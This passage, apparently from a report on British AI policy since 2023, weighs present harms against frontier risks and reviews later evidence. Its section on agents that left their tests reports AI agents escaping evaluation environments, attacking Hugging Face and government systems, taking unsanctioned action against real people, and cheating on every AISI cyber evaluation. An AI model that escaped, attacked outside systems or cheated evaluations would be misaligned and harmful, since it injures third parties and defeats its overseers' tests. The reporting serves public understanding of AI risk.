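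Clifford explained why this division might make sense. Outside frontier AI, he said, the technology mostly changes the scale of a problem rather than its nature. Faking a photograph of an MP to put off voters is the same offence whether someone uses Photoshop or an AI model. A medicine has to be safe whether a person or a machine designed it. AI may produce many more fakes and drugs, so regulators will need more staff and better skills, but they may not need new powers.

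He made an exception for general-purpose models. A bank, a hospital and a criminal can all use the same one, so no single regulator covers it. A small company that builds a product on GPT-4 cannot realistically check the underlying model. If the state tests that model once, before release, thousands of businesses can rely on the result. On this account, ministers built a new body for frontier AI to fill a gap in existing regulation, and the decision was not a judgement about whether extinction mattered more than discrimination.

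Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, doubted that the rest of the system was complete. He said it would be a remarkable coincidence if AI had changed so fast and no regulator needed its powers adjusted. Mian answered that the department had seen no evidence of a gap and would keep looking. McLean agreed with a peer that regulators might need more money and skills. That fits Clifford's argument, but it also means that the division of labour would work only if ministers funded the regulators too.

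Camrose conceded that the government had changed its emphasis. He said the white paper had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", in tone if not in substance, and that ministers had since spoken publicly mostly about the summit and the institute. He did not think either emphasis was right alone. He saw safety as a condition for innovation because people would adopt AI only if they could trust it.

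### Whether bias counted as safety

Clifford told MPs that he rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks. He said that twelve months was a long time in AI and that companies would release much more powerful models within that time. Mian agreed that some of the risks people called long-term might arrive soon.

They had a point about timing, since a model due in 2024 would arrive before most laws that Parliament might pass. But expecting frontier risks the following year rather than in the distant future did not answer the critics' main complaint, which was about evidence. Investigators could already find people whom an employer's software had wrongly rejected, while there was no such evidence of harm from models that did not yet exist.

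Clark asked Clifford whether bias was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied, adding that Mian was better placed to speak about wider policy. He later said it was a matter of semantics whether a model's bias against working-class users was a safety question, because developers had to deal with it in the next generation of models either way. He acknowledged that governments still disagreed about whether discrimination and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues.

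Mian instead distinguished safety from "non-safety issues" connected with the use of AI. He said the gap in British policy had been "on the safety side", so the government was investing there and leaving the other issues to existing regulators. Clark asked whether biased algorithms for choosing tenants weren't a safety matter too, and Mian replied that safety included problems that were happening now. When Clark asked what instructions regulators would therefore receive, Mian went back to the powers they already had. McLean classed bias and misinformation as "short-term safety worries".

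Whether bias counted as a safety issue affected who would have to address it. If it did, critics could ask the institute to spend some of its money on it. Otherwise, they had to look to regulators, and Birtwistle had said there were none for benefits and recruitment. Camrose said the institute would receive about £400 million over the rest of the decade, provided that it continued to prove its value. Greenhalgh could not give peers a figure for the central team that was to support regulators.

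Even Clifford's broader definition would have left out many present harms. It covered bias in a chatbot, but the summit would still have excluded the system that scores requests for benefit advances, however he classified its errors. His answer therefore rebuts the claim that the government ignored bias, but it is a much weaker response to people harmed by older or simpler systems.

### What Hogarth put first

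Critics had reason to expect Hogarth to focus on the risk of human extinction. In April 2023, two months before his appointment, he published an essay in the Financial Times about what he called "God-like AI". He warned that it could be beyond human control and could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he argued that companies should put more money into making AI follow human intentions, cooperate instead of racing, and accept some government oversight.

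By September, Hogarth's examples had changed. In TIME's interview *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said the taskforce would give priority to near-term risks such as cyberattacks and biosecurity, the two concerns that had led to its change of name.

He repeated this to the Lords a few days later, citing the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers and demanded payment. It had disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts and caused £90 million of damage. He said such national security problems affect ordinary patients, and that people were now briefing the government about serious increases in some of these risks. Asked whether he was neglecting the opportunities of AI, he called it "a sequencing challenge". The taskforce would begin with national security and build up its other work in parallel, he said, because he had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once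 tend to achieve nothing.

Hogarth's emphasis had clearly moved from machines that might escape human control to people who might misuse them, but there is less evidence that his beliefs had changed. On the first day of the summit he again spoke of experts who feared that uncontrolled advances in AI could have catastrophic consequences, and said he worried that progress would outrun society's ability to protect itself. The taskforce had also chosen partners who studied loss of control. Hogarth now answered to a prime minister and worked with security officials, and they could act on cyberattacks and biological weapons far more easily than on a hypothetical superintelligence.

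The change weakens the charge that the taskforce was preoccupied with extinction, because its first priorities would have made sense even to someone who thought extinction impossible. It does little to answer the complaint about present harms, because Hogarth's list still began with attacks that future models might make worse, and he did not tell peers when the taskforce would prioritise discrimination or surveillance.

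### Support from outside government

Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit although he did not share others' fears of extinction. In the university's collection of comments, he said that killer robots were not at the top of his list of worries and that hype was harmful, but he argued that the alternative to the summit "was not a better event – the alternative was nothing at all." He compared AI with the early internet, when governments let their countries become dependent on technology that its makers had not designed to be secure.

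If Martin was right, the summit took no attention away from present harms, because no other meeting would have taken its place. His claim is plausible for an international event that Sunak personally wanted. It is harder to apply to the taskforce, since ministers could have spent £100 million on many other things. Martin also wanted the conversation to broaden after Bletchley, and warned against letting the largest technology companies capture it.

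Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, welcomed the Bletchley Declaration as a sign that countries agreed frontier AI carried significant risks, including catastrophic ones if developers did not put safety first. But he said in The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* that attention to emerging risks "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms", meaning harms to fairness, privacy and human rights. He thus accepted much of what the critics had asked for. The same article reports that Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who had often criticised the attention given to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of dangers in the declaration.

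Russ Shaw, who leads the industry network London Tech Advocates and did not attend, supported the focus for a more general reason. He told Computer Weekly that governments tend to get caught up in the present and spend too little time on what is coming. He still hoped officials would bring the discussion back to the present afterwards.

### Price on small chances of catastrophe

None of these defences explains why ministers should give time to a risk that most people might think very unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, tried to explain this two weeks before the summit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) was his reply to an editorial in which the science journal Nature told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

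He used commercial aviation to gauge how much safety people expect. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, which he rounded to one accident per ten million flights. He reasoned that since people insist on that standard when a few hundred lives are at stake, they should accept no greater chance of everyone dying.

A one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth is equivalent, on average, to 800 deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance to eight million. A sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that AI will never cause extinction still allows a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is 100,000 times Price's limit of one in ten million. To dismiss the subject altogether, someone would have to be almost perfectly certain, and Price doubted that any of the experts who dismissed it had met that standard.

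The standard objection is that this reasoning would justify too much. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward the next day. The man thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but by this reasoning he should still hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough to outweigh the tiny chance of getting it. Similarly, anyone who can imagine a terrible enough disaster could demand a government's attention with hardly any evidence, and a government that always agreed would have no time for anything else.

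The probabilities are also much less reliable than they look. Price's figure for aviation comes from counting flights and accidents, but the risk of extinction can't be estimated that way. McLean told peers that she could describe in detail how a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but that scientists had no such "engineer's description" of the path from present AI to catastrophe. Without one, people have little basis for deciding whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

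Price can partly answer this objection, because he tells governments to listen to experts, not to every stranger with a frightening story, and some of the most respected scientists in AI had raised this concern. The lack of a clear path to catastrophe is also a reason to pay for research, and McLean said that the AI Safety Institute would work on that. The objection is more damaging to using his principle to set a budget. A programme that reduced a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction by one per cent would save 80,000 lives on average, which would easily justify £100 million. But in 2023 nobody could say whether the taskforce would reduce the chance by that much, or at all.

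Price's argument therefore works best against people like Noel Sharkey, who thought there was no existential threat to discuss. It gives ministers a good reason to have some people working on the problem, but does not settle whether that work should come first. Price did not claim that it should. He wanted governments to deal with present and future risks together, and saw the quarrel between the two camps as a distraction.

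## Did attention to extinction crowd out work on present harms?

If concern about extinction crowded out work on present harms, that work should have slowed after the spring of 2023, when ministers became interested in extreme risks. Critics had suggested this could happen through diverted attention, a narrow definition of safety, or delays in making rules. Of these, researchers have studied attention most directly, though mainly among the public and in the United States.

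### What happened to public attention

In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, Grunewald (2023) looked for signs that work on present harms had suffered after spring 2023. He published it in December on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement that some critics blamed for the government's agenda. He works in AI governance and wrote that he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on current harms.

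Grunewald's evidence on policy was mostly American. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. Grunewald counted the Bletchley Park summit as some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four sessions on risk related to existential risk. He gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting has good reason to concentrate on global dangers. However, the summit is more relevant to a dispute about Britain.

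Grunewald also examined Google searches from January 2022. Searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics were higher after the surge of interest in existential risk than in the months before it, but the general boom in AI could explain that. He therefore used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI as a whole. He could not distinguish the effect from zero for 10 of his 14 topics, including the two British organisations on his list, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Interest in existential risk appeared to reduce searches for copyright and, slightly, for AI ethics. It appeared to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, and for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI companies. He assumed that no other event affected both kinds of search, which he acknowledged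 was unrealistic.

Funding for some critics grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. On 1 November, the summit's first day, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before attention to extinction surged. The grants are also weak evidence about the budgets of British regulators.

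Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They published the results in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how likely various possible effects of AI were and how much they would matter.

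Participants who read about catastrophe became more likely to think AI could cause one, but they did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophe stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. This was the only experiment with British participants, who made up half of its 3,000 people. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, showed no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. The participants had read only a few headlines, whereas people in Britain heard about the extinction statement and the summit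 for months.

### Why ministers' time is different

Participants in the experiments could give the highest rating to both extinction and bias, but ministers' time and the number of specialists in a department are limited. Ministers could therefore have neglected present harms even if the public remained just as worried about them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws a similar distinction. According to the review, the experiments count against the idea that frightening stories simply distract individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. British critics were mostly complaining about these effects on institutions.

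The best direct evidence on this question comes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body that worked on bias and on transparency about public-sector algorithms. According to minutes of a meeting on 5 September 2023 (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023), its staff told their outside advisory board that the government's growing emphasis on AI safety had created extra work for them. They were helping with the summit and leading the government's response to the House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Board members worried that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would leave too few people to keep up momentum on algorithmic transparency. They also told Sir John Whittingdale, a minister in the centre's department, they were concerned about support for its work amid competing priorities.

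These advisers knew the centre well, and they named a programme that might suffer. But they were describing a risk, and the minutes do not record how many people moved or what they stopped doing. Some of the centre's other new tasks, such as work on AI skills and on a £1 million annual prize, had little to do with extinction. The centre was also still preparing to open a competition in October to reduce bias in AI systems, and updating its guidance on AI in recruitment. The minutes therefore show pressure on staff, but not that work on present harms shrank.

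### The end of the advisory board

That was the board's last meeting. The board closed on 9 September, less than two months before the summit. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, an anonymous former member said officials had told the board at short notice, around August, that it would be closed. Neil Lawrence, its interim chair, said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

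The department said the members had served fixed terms and that it would now consult a wider group of experts. Viscount Camrose gave the same explanation in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) lists terms from 2021 to 2023 for four departing members, including Lawrence. Ministers let the terms expire and chose not to appoint a new board, so "sacked" is probably too strong.

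That choice still made the centre somewhat less independent. The anonymous member said the board had kept minutes and that its members were appointed through the standard public process, unlike the pool of experts that officials were putting together. Officials can call on an expert from a pool for advice on one project, but that expert has no regular meeting at which to tell a minister that the government's priorities are wrong, as the board did four days before it closed.

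Ministers had begun to lose interest in the centre before they took up existential risk. A former senior official told The Record that the centre's founders had expected in 2018 that it would become independent of government, perhaps with a basis in law. By the time it was working under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the official said, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". In early 2023 the government brought it fully inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's focus on frontier AI may later have made it easier to let the centre's board go.

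The centre's later history fits that account. The government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and then, in January 2025 under Labour, split it up. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), staff working on transparency joined the Government Digital Service, and those working on ways to check AI systems joined a new AI Opportunities Unit. The unit said this would put specialists closer to the people adopting the technology. After the split, no single government body had the centre's original remit.

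### Whether the definition of safety left out bias

Officials were using "AI safety" in a narrow sense two months before Matt Clifford told MPs that bias was a safety risk. According to the minutes of the September meeting, when board members said the term was ambiguous, staff replied that for the taskforce and the summit it meant long-term frontier risks. The board warned Whittingdale that this framing could be divisive and suggested that the government define the term.

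The taskforce's research was broader than that meaning, since it included the summit demonstration of a model's bias against working-class users. For example, a school-leaver who mentioned a parent's manual job might get a less ambitious list of careers than one who mentioned a parent's law firm.

This kind of bias would be hard for one user to notice, since each person sees only their own answer. The demonstration shows that the taskforce was able and willing to test for it. But Clifford did not tell the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee which model the researchers had used or how large the difference was. Emran Mian also said that much of the work presented at the summit had not yet been peer reviewed.

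The AI Safety Institute's remit originally included bias but later narrowed. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Critics had warned that a narrow idea of safety would push bias aside, and this happened in 2025. But concern about extinction does not explain the change well. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and the ministers who dropped bias came from a different party and described the institute's purpose as security. The institute also still studies some of AI's effects on society, such as how far chatbots can change political opinions and how people rely on them for emotional support. These studies,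 like the summit, are about general-purpose models.

### The six transparency records

Greg Clark tested the argument about delay when Clifford and Mian appeared before his committee on 8 November 2023. He asked why Britain's institute would not direct regulators on discrimination, when the American government had said its own institute would. Mian replied that Britain had not waited for an institute, and that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had already created a way to record how public bodies used algorithms.

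The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that the government first published in November 2021. Public bodies use it to explain what an algorithmic tool does, why they use the tool and how it affects decisions. A completed record lets a charity find out, before any claimant complains, that a department scores benefit claims, and ask how officials checked the scores for bias.

Clark pointed out that the standard was voluntary, that public bodies had produced only six records, and that ministers had not mentioned it in their white paper. Mian accepted that it was voluntary and said more work was needed. Clark then contrasted it with a draft American memorandum that would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and report on uses such as screening tenants and predicting reoffending.

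Clark also tested Mian's claim that regulators needed no new powers. When he asked to see the department's assessment for the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, Mian offered to cover the point in the response to the white paper consultation or in a letter. Asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, Mian said he would have to check. The government had just set out its last programme of laws before a general election, and Clark warned that ministers might have to wait until 2025 to legislate.

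Mian's answers show that the department decided against new laws before examining at least one important regulator. They do not show that work on extinction caused the delay. Public bodies had been slow to publish records for well over a year before the extinction statement, and ministers left the standard out of a white paper published before they created the taskforce. The former board member who spoke to The Record was "surprised and disappointed" by that omission.

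Publication of records sped up after the government made the standard compulsory. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) dates the requirement to February 2024, when Sunak was still prime minister. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. That leaves six from before, the number Clark had cited. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total in 2026 at 125 and reports that departments met a commitment to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025.

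The rise from 6 to 125 records is an improvement, but the total is a rough measure of protection because it includes the Met Office's weather supercomputer as well as tools that help decide whom officials inspect. The requirement to publish covers central government departments and certain public bodies attached to them. Publishing a record is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. People can also learn from a record that a tool exists, but they don't gain a new way to challenge it.

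Sunak's government announced the requirement only three months after the summit. Either its work on frontier AI had still left it time to act, or preparing for the summit had delayed the decision until afterwards. The second explanation would support the critics, but it implies a delay of months, and the standard had already been voluntary for two years.

### The law on automated decisions

The law protecting people from automated decisions became less strict. In 2023, an organisation could make a significant decision about someone entirely by machine only if a contract made it necessary, another law authorised it or the person gave explicit consent. The bill that Susannah Copson criticised that year would have relaxed these limits. Mian cited the same bill at the November hearing as a sign that Parliament was keeping the law up to date with technology.

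The bill fell when Sunak called the 2024 election, but Labour took up much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows wholly automated decisions in most circumstances if organisations tell the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

Supporters can argue that these safeguards protect people better than consent does, because someone applying for a loan or a job is rarely free to refuse consent. But the change puts more of the burden on individuals, who have to suspect a mistake before they can challenge it. Neither version of the rules does much about the model that flags requests for benefit advances, because the rules apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and an official makes the final decision on these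 requests.

Sunak's ministers had found parliamentary time for looser rules in 2023, which already counted against crowding out, and Labour's ministers then did the same.

### Telling distraction from reluctance

A government might neglect present harms because it is distracted by extinction risk or because it dislikes regulation. If ministers had been distracted, they would have set aside existing plans for dealing with present harms in 2023 and returned to them after the summit. If they disliked regulation, they would have had few such plans to begin with and would have been just as slow to regulate frontier AI.

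On the whole, reluctance to regulate explains the record better than attention to extinction does. Ministers chose to avoid new law in March 2023, before the extinction statement, and Mian told MPs in November that they were not pursuing even the limited duty on regulators suggested in the white paper. They had no bill on frontier models either. After Labour came to power in 2024, ministers talked less about extinction, but the government still dropped bias from the institute's focus and relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the new government had its own priorities, above all economic growth. The main exception is the transparency standard, on which Sunak's government took the decisive step.

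Distraction could still have made an already reluctant government do less. A minister with little enthusiasm for a programme may be quicker to lend its staff to a summit, and the advisory board feared something like this. If so, talk of extinction would have delayed the centre's work on transparency by some months, but it would not explain why Britain lacked stronger laws.

Staffing records could settle that smaller question by showing how many people worked on algorithmic transparency in each month of 2023, who left for the summit or the taskforce, and whether they came back. For the larger question, the most useful document would be the advice ministers received before they left the duty on regulators out of their programme for Parliament. If officials wrote that the department could not prepare the measure because of its work on the summit, that would be evidence of the displacement critics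 alleged. If they wrote that the duty would burden business or discourage investment, ministers would probably have left it out even without any fear of extinction.

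## Were the frontier risks too speculative to lead policy?

Matt Clifford told MPs that the risk from the models of 2023 was relatively low and that much more powerful models would follow within a year. Critics objected to basing policy on that prediction. In the open letter, which the TUC helped to coordinate, the signatories complained of "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI, and Michael Birtwistle criticised a focus on models that did not exist yet. On the day the summit opened, Damini Satija of Amnesty International said that Britain must not be "led by speculation" about existential threats.

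"Remote" can mean far off or unlikely. Measurements since 2023 can show whether AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI were far off, but not how likely AI is to cause human extinction, because most of these risks are not existential.

Some critics also expected rapid change. Two weeks before the summit, Birtwistle told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that foundation models made "fast and sometimes unpredictable jumps in capability", and that models able to use tools and act with more autonomy might introduce new risks. He told Tech Monitor that testing models before release could address "hypothetical AI risks" while protecting people now. He and Clifford agreed on testing but disagreed about how much of the government's effort should depend on a forecast when it already had evidence of other harms.

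### Clifford's forecast and the hacking tests

Clifford forecast that investment in a single model would rise at least tenfold. This is hard to check, because his figure for GPT-4 was a rumour and AI companies rarely publish what a model cost. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the new systems could be "many times more powerful", and that most industry observers expected them in the summer of 2024. He called it an open question whether anyone could use a model to carry out a large-scale cyberattack.

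The AI Security Institute (AISI), the successor to the taskforce, has been testing that since 2023. It first questioned models through a chat window and later set them hacking puzzles graded from beginner to expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of spring 2024 could barely complete the beginner puzzles. No model completed an expert puzzle before April 2025, 17 months after Clifford gave evidence. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

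Real attackers have to string dozens of steps together, which a puzzle that tests one skill can't capture. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, an estimated 20 hours of work for a human expert. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. A newer version finished in six of ten the following month.

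Clifford was right about the direction of change but, on this measure, expected it too soon. The models of 2024 did not make hacking by AI a serious threat, but those of 2026 came much closer to doing so, within three years of his evidence.

AISI underestimated how fast AI's cyber capabilities were improving. It measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The next two models it reported on exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These figures are rough, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and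 the newest models failed very few tasks. But AISI notes that METR, a research non-profit, found a similar rate for software tasks.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the test in every run they completed, 23 in all. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by the newest model cost $168.

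The result comes with major caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no human team was watching the network or responding to the attack. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. But AISI thought the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

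Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Attackers have also begun to use AI outside the laboratory. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack disabled some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. Neither report explains how much the attackers relied on AI. In 2023, one of the critics' main examples of present harm was this department's use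 of algorithms to flag benefit claims. Claimants who cannot reach its website after a cyberattack also suffer present harm, from a danger that ministers had classed as a frontier risk.

Ian Hogarth had warned that other developers would soon catch up with the leaders, and this has held for hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in 2025. Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, a government may therefore have less than a year before criminals can run a similar model without the developer's safeguards. AISI cautioned, however, that open models might not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

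### Biological weapons

The sceptics have a stronger case on biology. The fear in 2023 was that a chatbot would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The chatbot would have to give useful answers, and the person would have to turn them into successful laboratory work. Researchers have now tested both stages with novices.

The first stage is well supported. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on biological subjects with either a language model or ordinary internet access. Access to a model raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On one coding task, it raised the average score from 0.167 to 0.778. But the two groups did about equally well on a set of long written virology problems.

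Novices with AI did not show the same advantage in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to work with or without language models, and found no significant difference on its main measure. Random assignment prevented keener or more able people from choosing the AI. The researchers also registered their analysis before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards. Most earlier studies of hands-on work had ten or fewer participants or were short.

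One explanation for the difference between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a cell culture looks wrong, so someone with the correct instructions can still fail.

The trial weakens the case for treating chatbots as an immediate biological danger. However, its statistically non-significant result does not rule out a modest benefit to novices, so it does not refute the judgement at Bletchley Park that GPT-4 made such attacks slightly easier. The trial also used models from mid-2025, before the rapid advances in hacking of 2026, and it is unknown whether newer models would help novices more. It did not test how much the models could help a trained biologist.

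In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, warned that someone could use a personal computer to build a specialised model for designing DNA or proteins, and that even an expert might not recognise a harmful design. One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of such models' training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for protein models anyone can download, but that users might be able to undo it with further training.

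### Agents that left their tests

In 2023 the government defined loss of control broadly, as an advanced system no longer acting as its builders intended. By that definition, loss of control happened several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising a Guardian article in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, reported that agents have also left their test environments and attacked systems belonging to Australia's health ministry and US government bodies.

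AISI had an incident of its own that month. During a routine cyber test, agents took what it called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI says its security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July and staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. It had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to find out what a capable attacker could achieve. Such tests are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in public use. But the incident shows that a state body can cause harm when it tests for dangerous abilities.

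A model could pose these risks without wanting to escape. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. A model that cheats is pursuing the goal it was given by means its testers did not allow. If breaking into someone else's computer is the easiest way to get a high score, an agent with enough skill and access may do it.

These incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, but they are a long way from extinction. No agent met the conditions that the government's paper on possible futures set for an existential threat, such as gaining control over critical systems. People at AISI noticed what was happening and investigated. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely in 2023 has reason to raise the estimate a little, because there are now real examples of one early step towards it. The size of the increase depends on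 how probable the later steps are, which no test has measured. Dame Angela McLean's complaint that scientists had no "engineer's description" of the path to catastrophe still applies.

### The forecasts about jobs

Some critics made forecasts too. They urged ministers to prepare for mass job losses, and one cited the Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million jobs at risk. The open letter's signatories, however, wrote about people losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, which was already happening, and gave no estimate of future unemployment.

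Economists still disagree about how far this has begun. Researchers at Stanford University have found weaker employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though not widespread job losses. Others dispute that AI is the cause. Employers may also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise, or after recruiting too many people in a boom. If those pressures fall hardest on occupations that are also exposed to AI, such as software development, a comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs will overstate AI's effect.

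Even a clear effect on young workers would not confirm the larger forecast. A job counts as at risk if AI could do some of its tasks, and the employer may respond by changing the job rather than abolishing it. In February 2026, AISI published a pilot study, run with the UK government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. The study is useful but cannot settle whether jobs will be lost, because if an employee can write reports twice as fast, the employer may ask for more reports or keep fewer staff.

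The forecast of mass unemployment therefore has less support so far than the forecast about hacking, but evidence for it, as for the fear about biological weapons, may take longer to appear.

### How far a government should act on forecasts

Birtwistle argued on the eve of the summit that "we do not need better evidence to justify the regulation of AI", because researchers had spent over a decade documenting its effects. Wheeler, in the same collection, accepted that AI was already causing widespread harm and that efforts to fix it had fallen short. But she said that harms on the scale discussed at Bletchley Park "can't be addressed after they have occurred".

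Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different harms. A benefit office can correct its software and pay a claimant whose money was wrongly delayed, although the claimant may have gone hungry in the meantime, whereas no one can reverse an epidemic. The harder a harm is to repair, the less certain a government needs to be before it acts. Neither this principle nor Huw Price's argument about small chances of catastrophe determines how much to spend.

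The harm from acting on a mistaken forecast also matters. If frontier models had stopped improving in 2024, the government would have wasted part of the taskforce's £100 million and some ministers' time, but the researchers it had hired could have moved to other problems. A mistaken law banning large models would have done much more harm. Clifford's forecast was strong enough to justify funding the taskforce, but his estimate of the date was too uncertain to justify a ban.

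Some precautions are worth taking whether or not the forecast is right. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, take offline any old systems they could not protect, and practise responding to attacks. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, and it would protect a hospital from an ordinary criminal as well as from an AI model.

The record since 2023 does not show that one side generally predicted better. Clifford and Hogarth were more accurate about hacking than anyone who took "remote" to mean decades away, while the novices' laboratory results support the doubters. The critics were most convincing when they described existing problems. Satija pointed out that Sunak had just praised AI for catching benefit cheats while ignoring research on discrimination by such systems. A few months later, officials found disparities in their own model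 for benefit advances.

Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, proposed in 2023 that governments regulate in stages, keeping high-risk tools in controlled settings at first and allowing wider use as the rules improve. Test results could help decide when to move between stages. Parliament could, for example, require extra safeguards for any model that passes a specified hacking test, so that the duty would take effect only if the danger appeared. But the tests would have to keep up with the models. A model solved the Zero Energy test, which took five months to build, the first time AISI used it.

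## Whose aims did the resulting policy serve?

If access to ministers shaped British policy, the groups with the best access should have come closest to getting what they wanted. Most of them published their aims by the time of the summit or soon afterwards, so their aims can be compared with the results.

### What each group asked for

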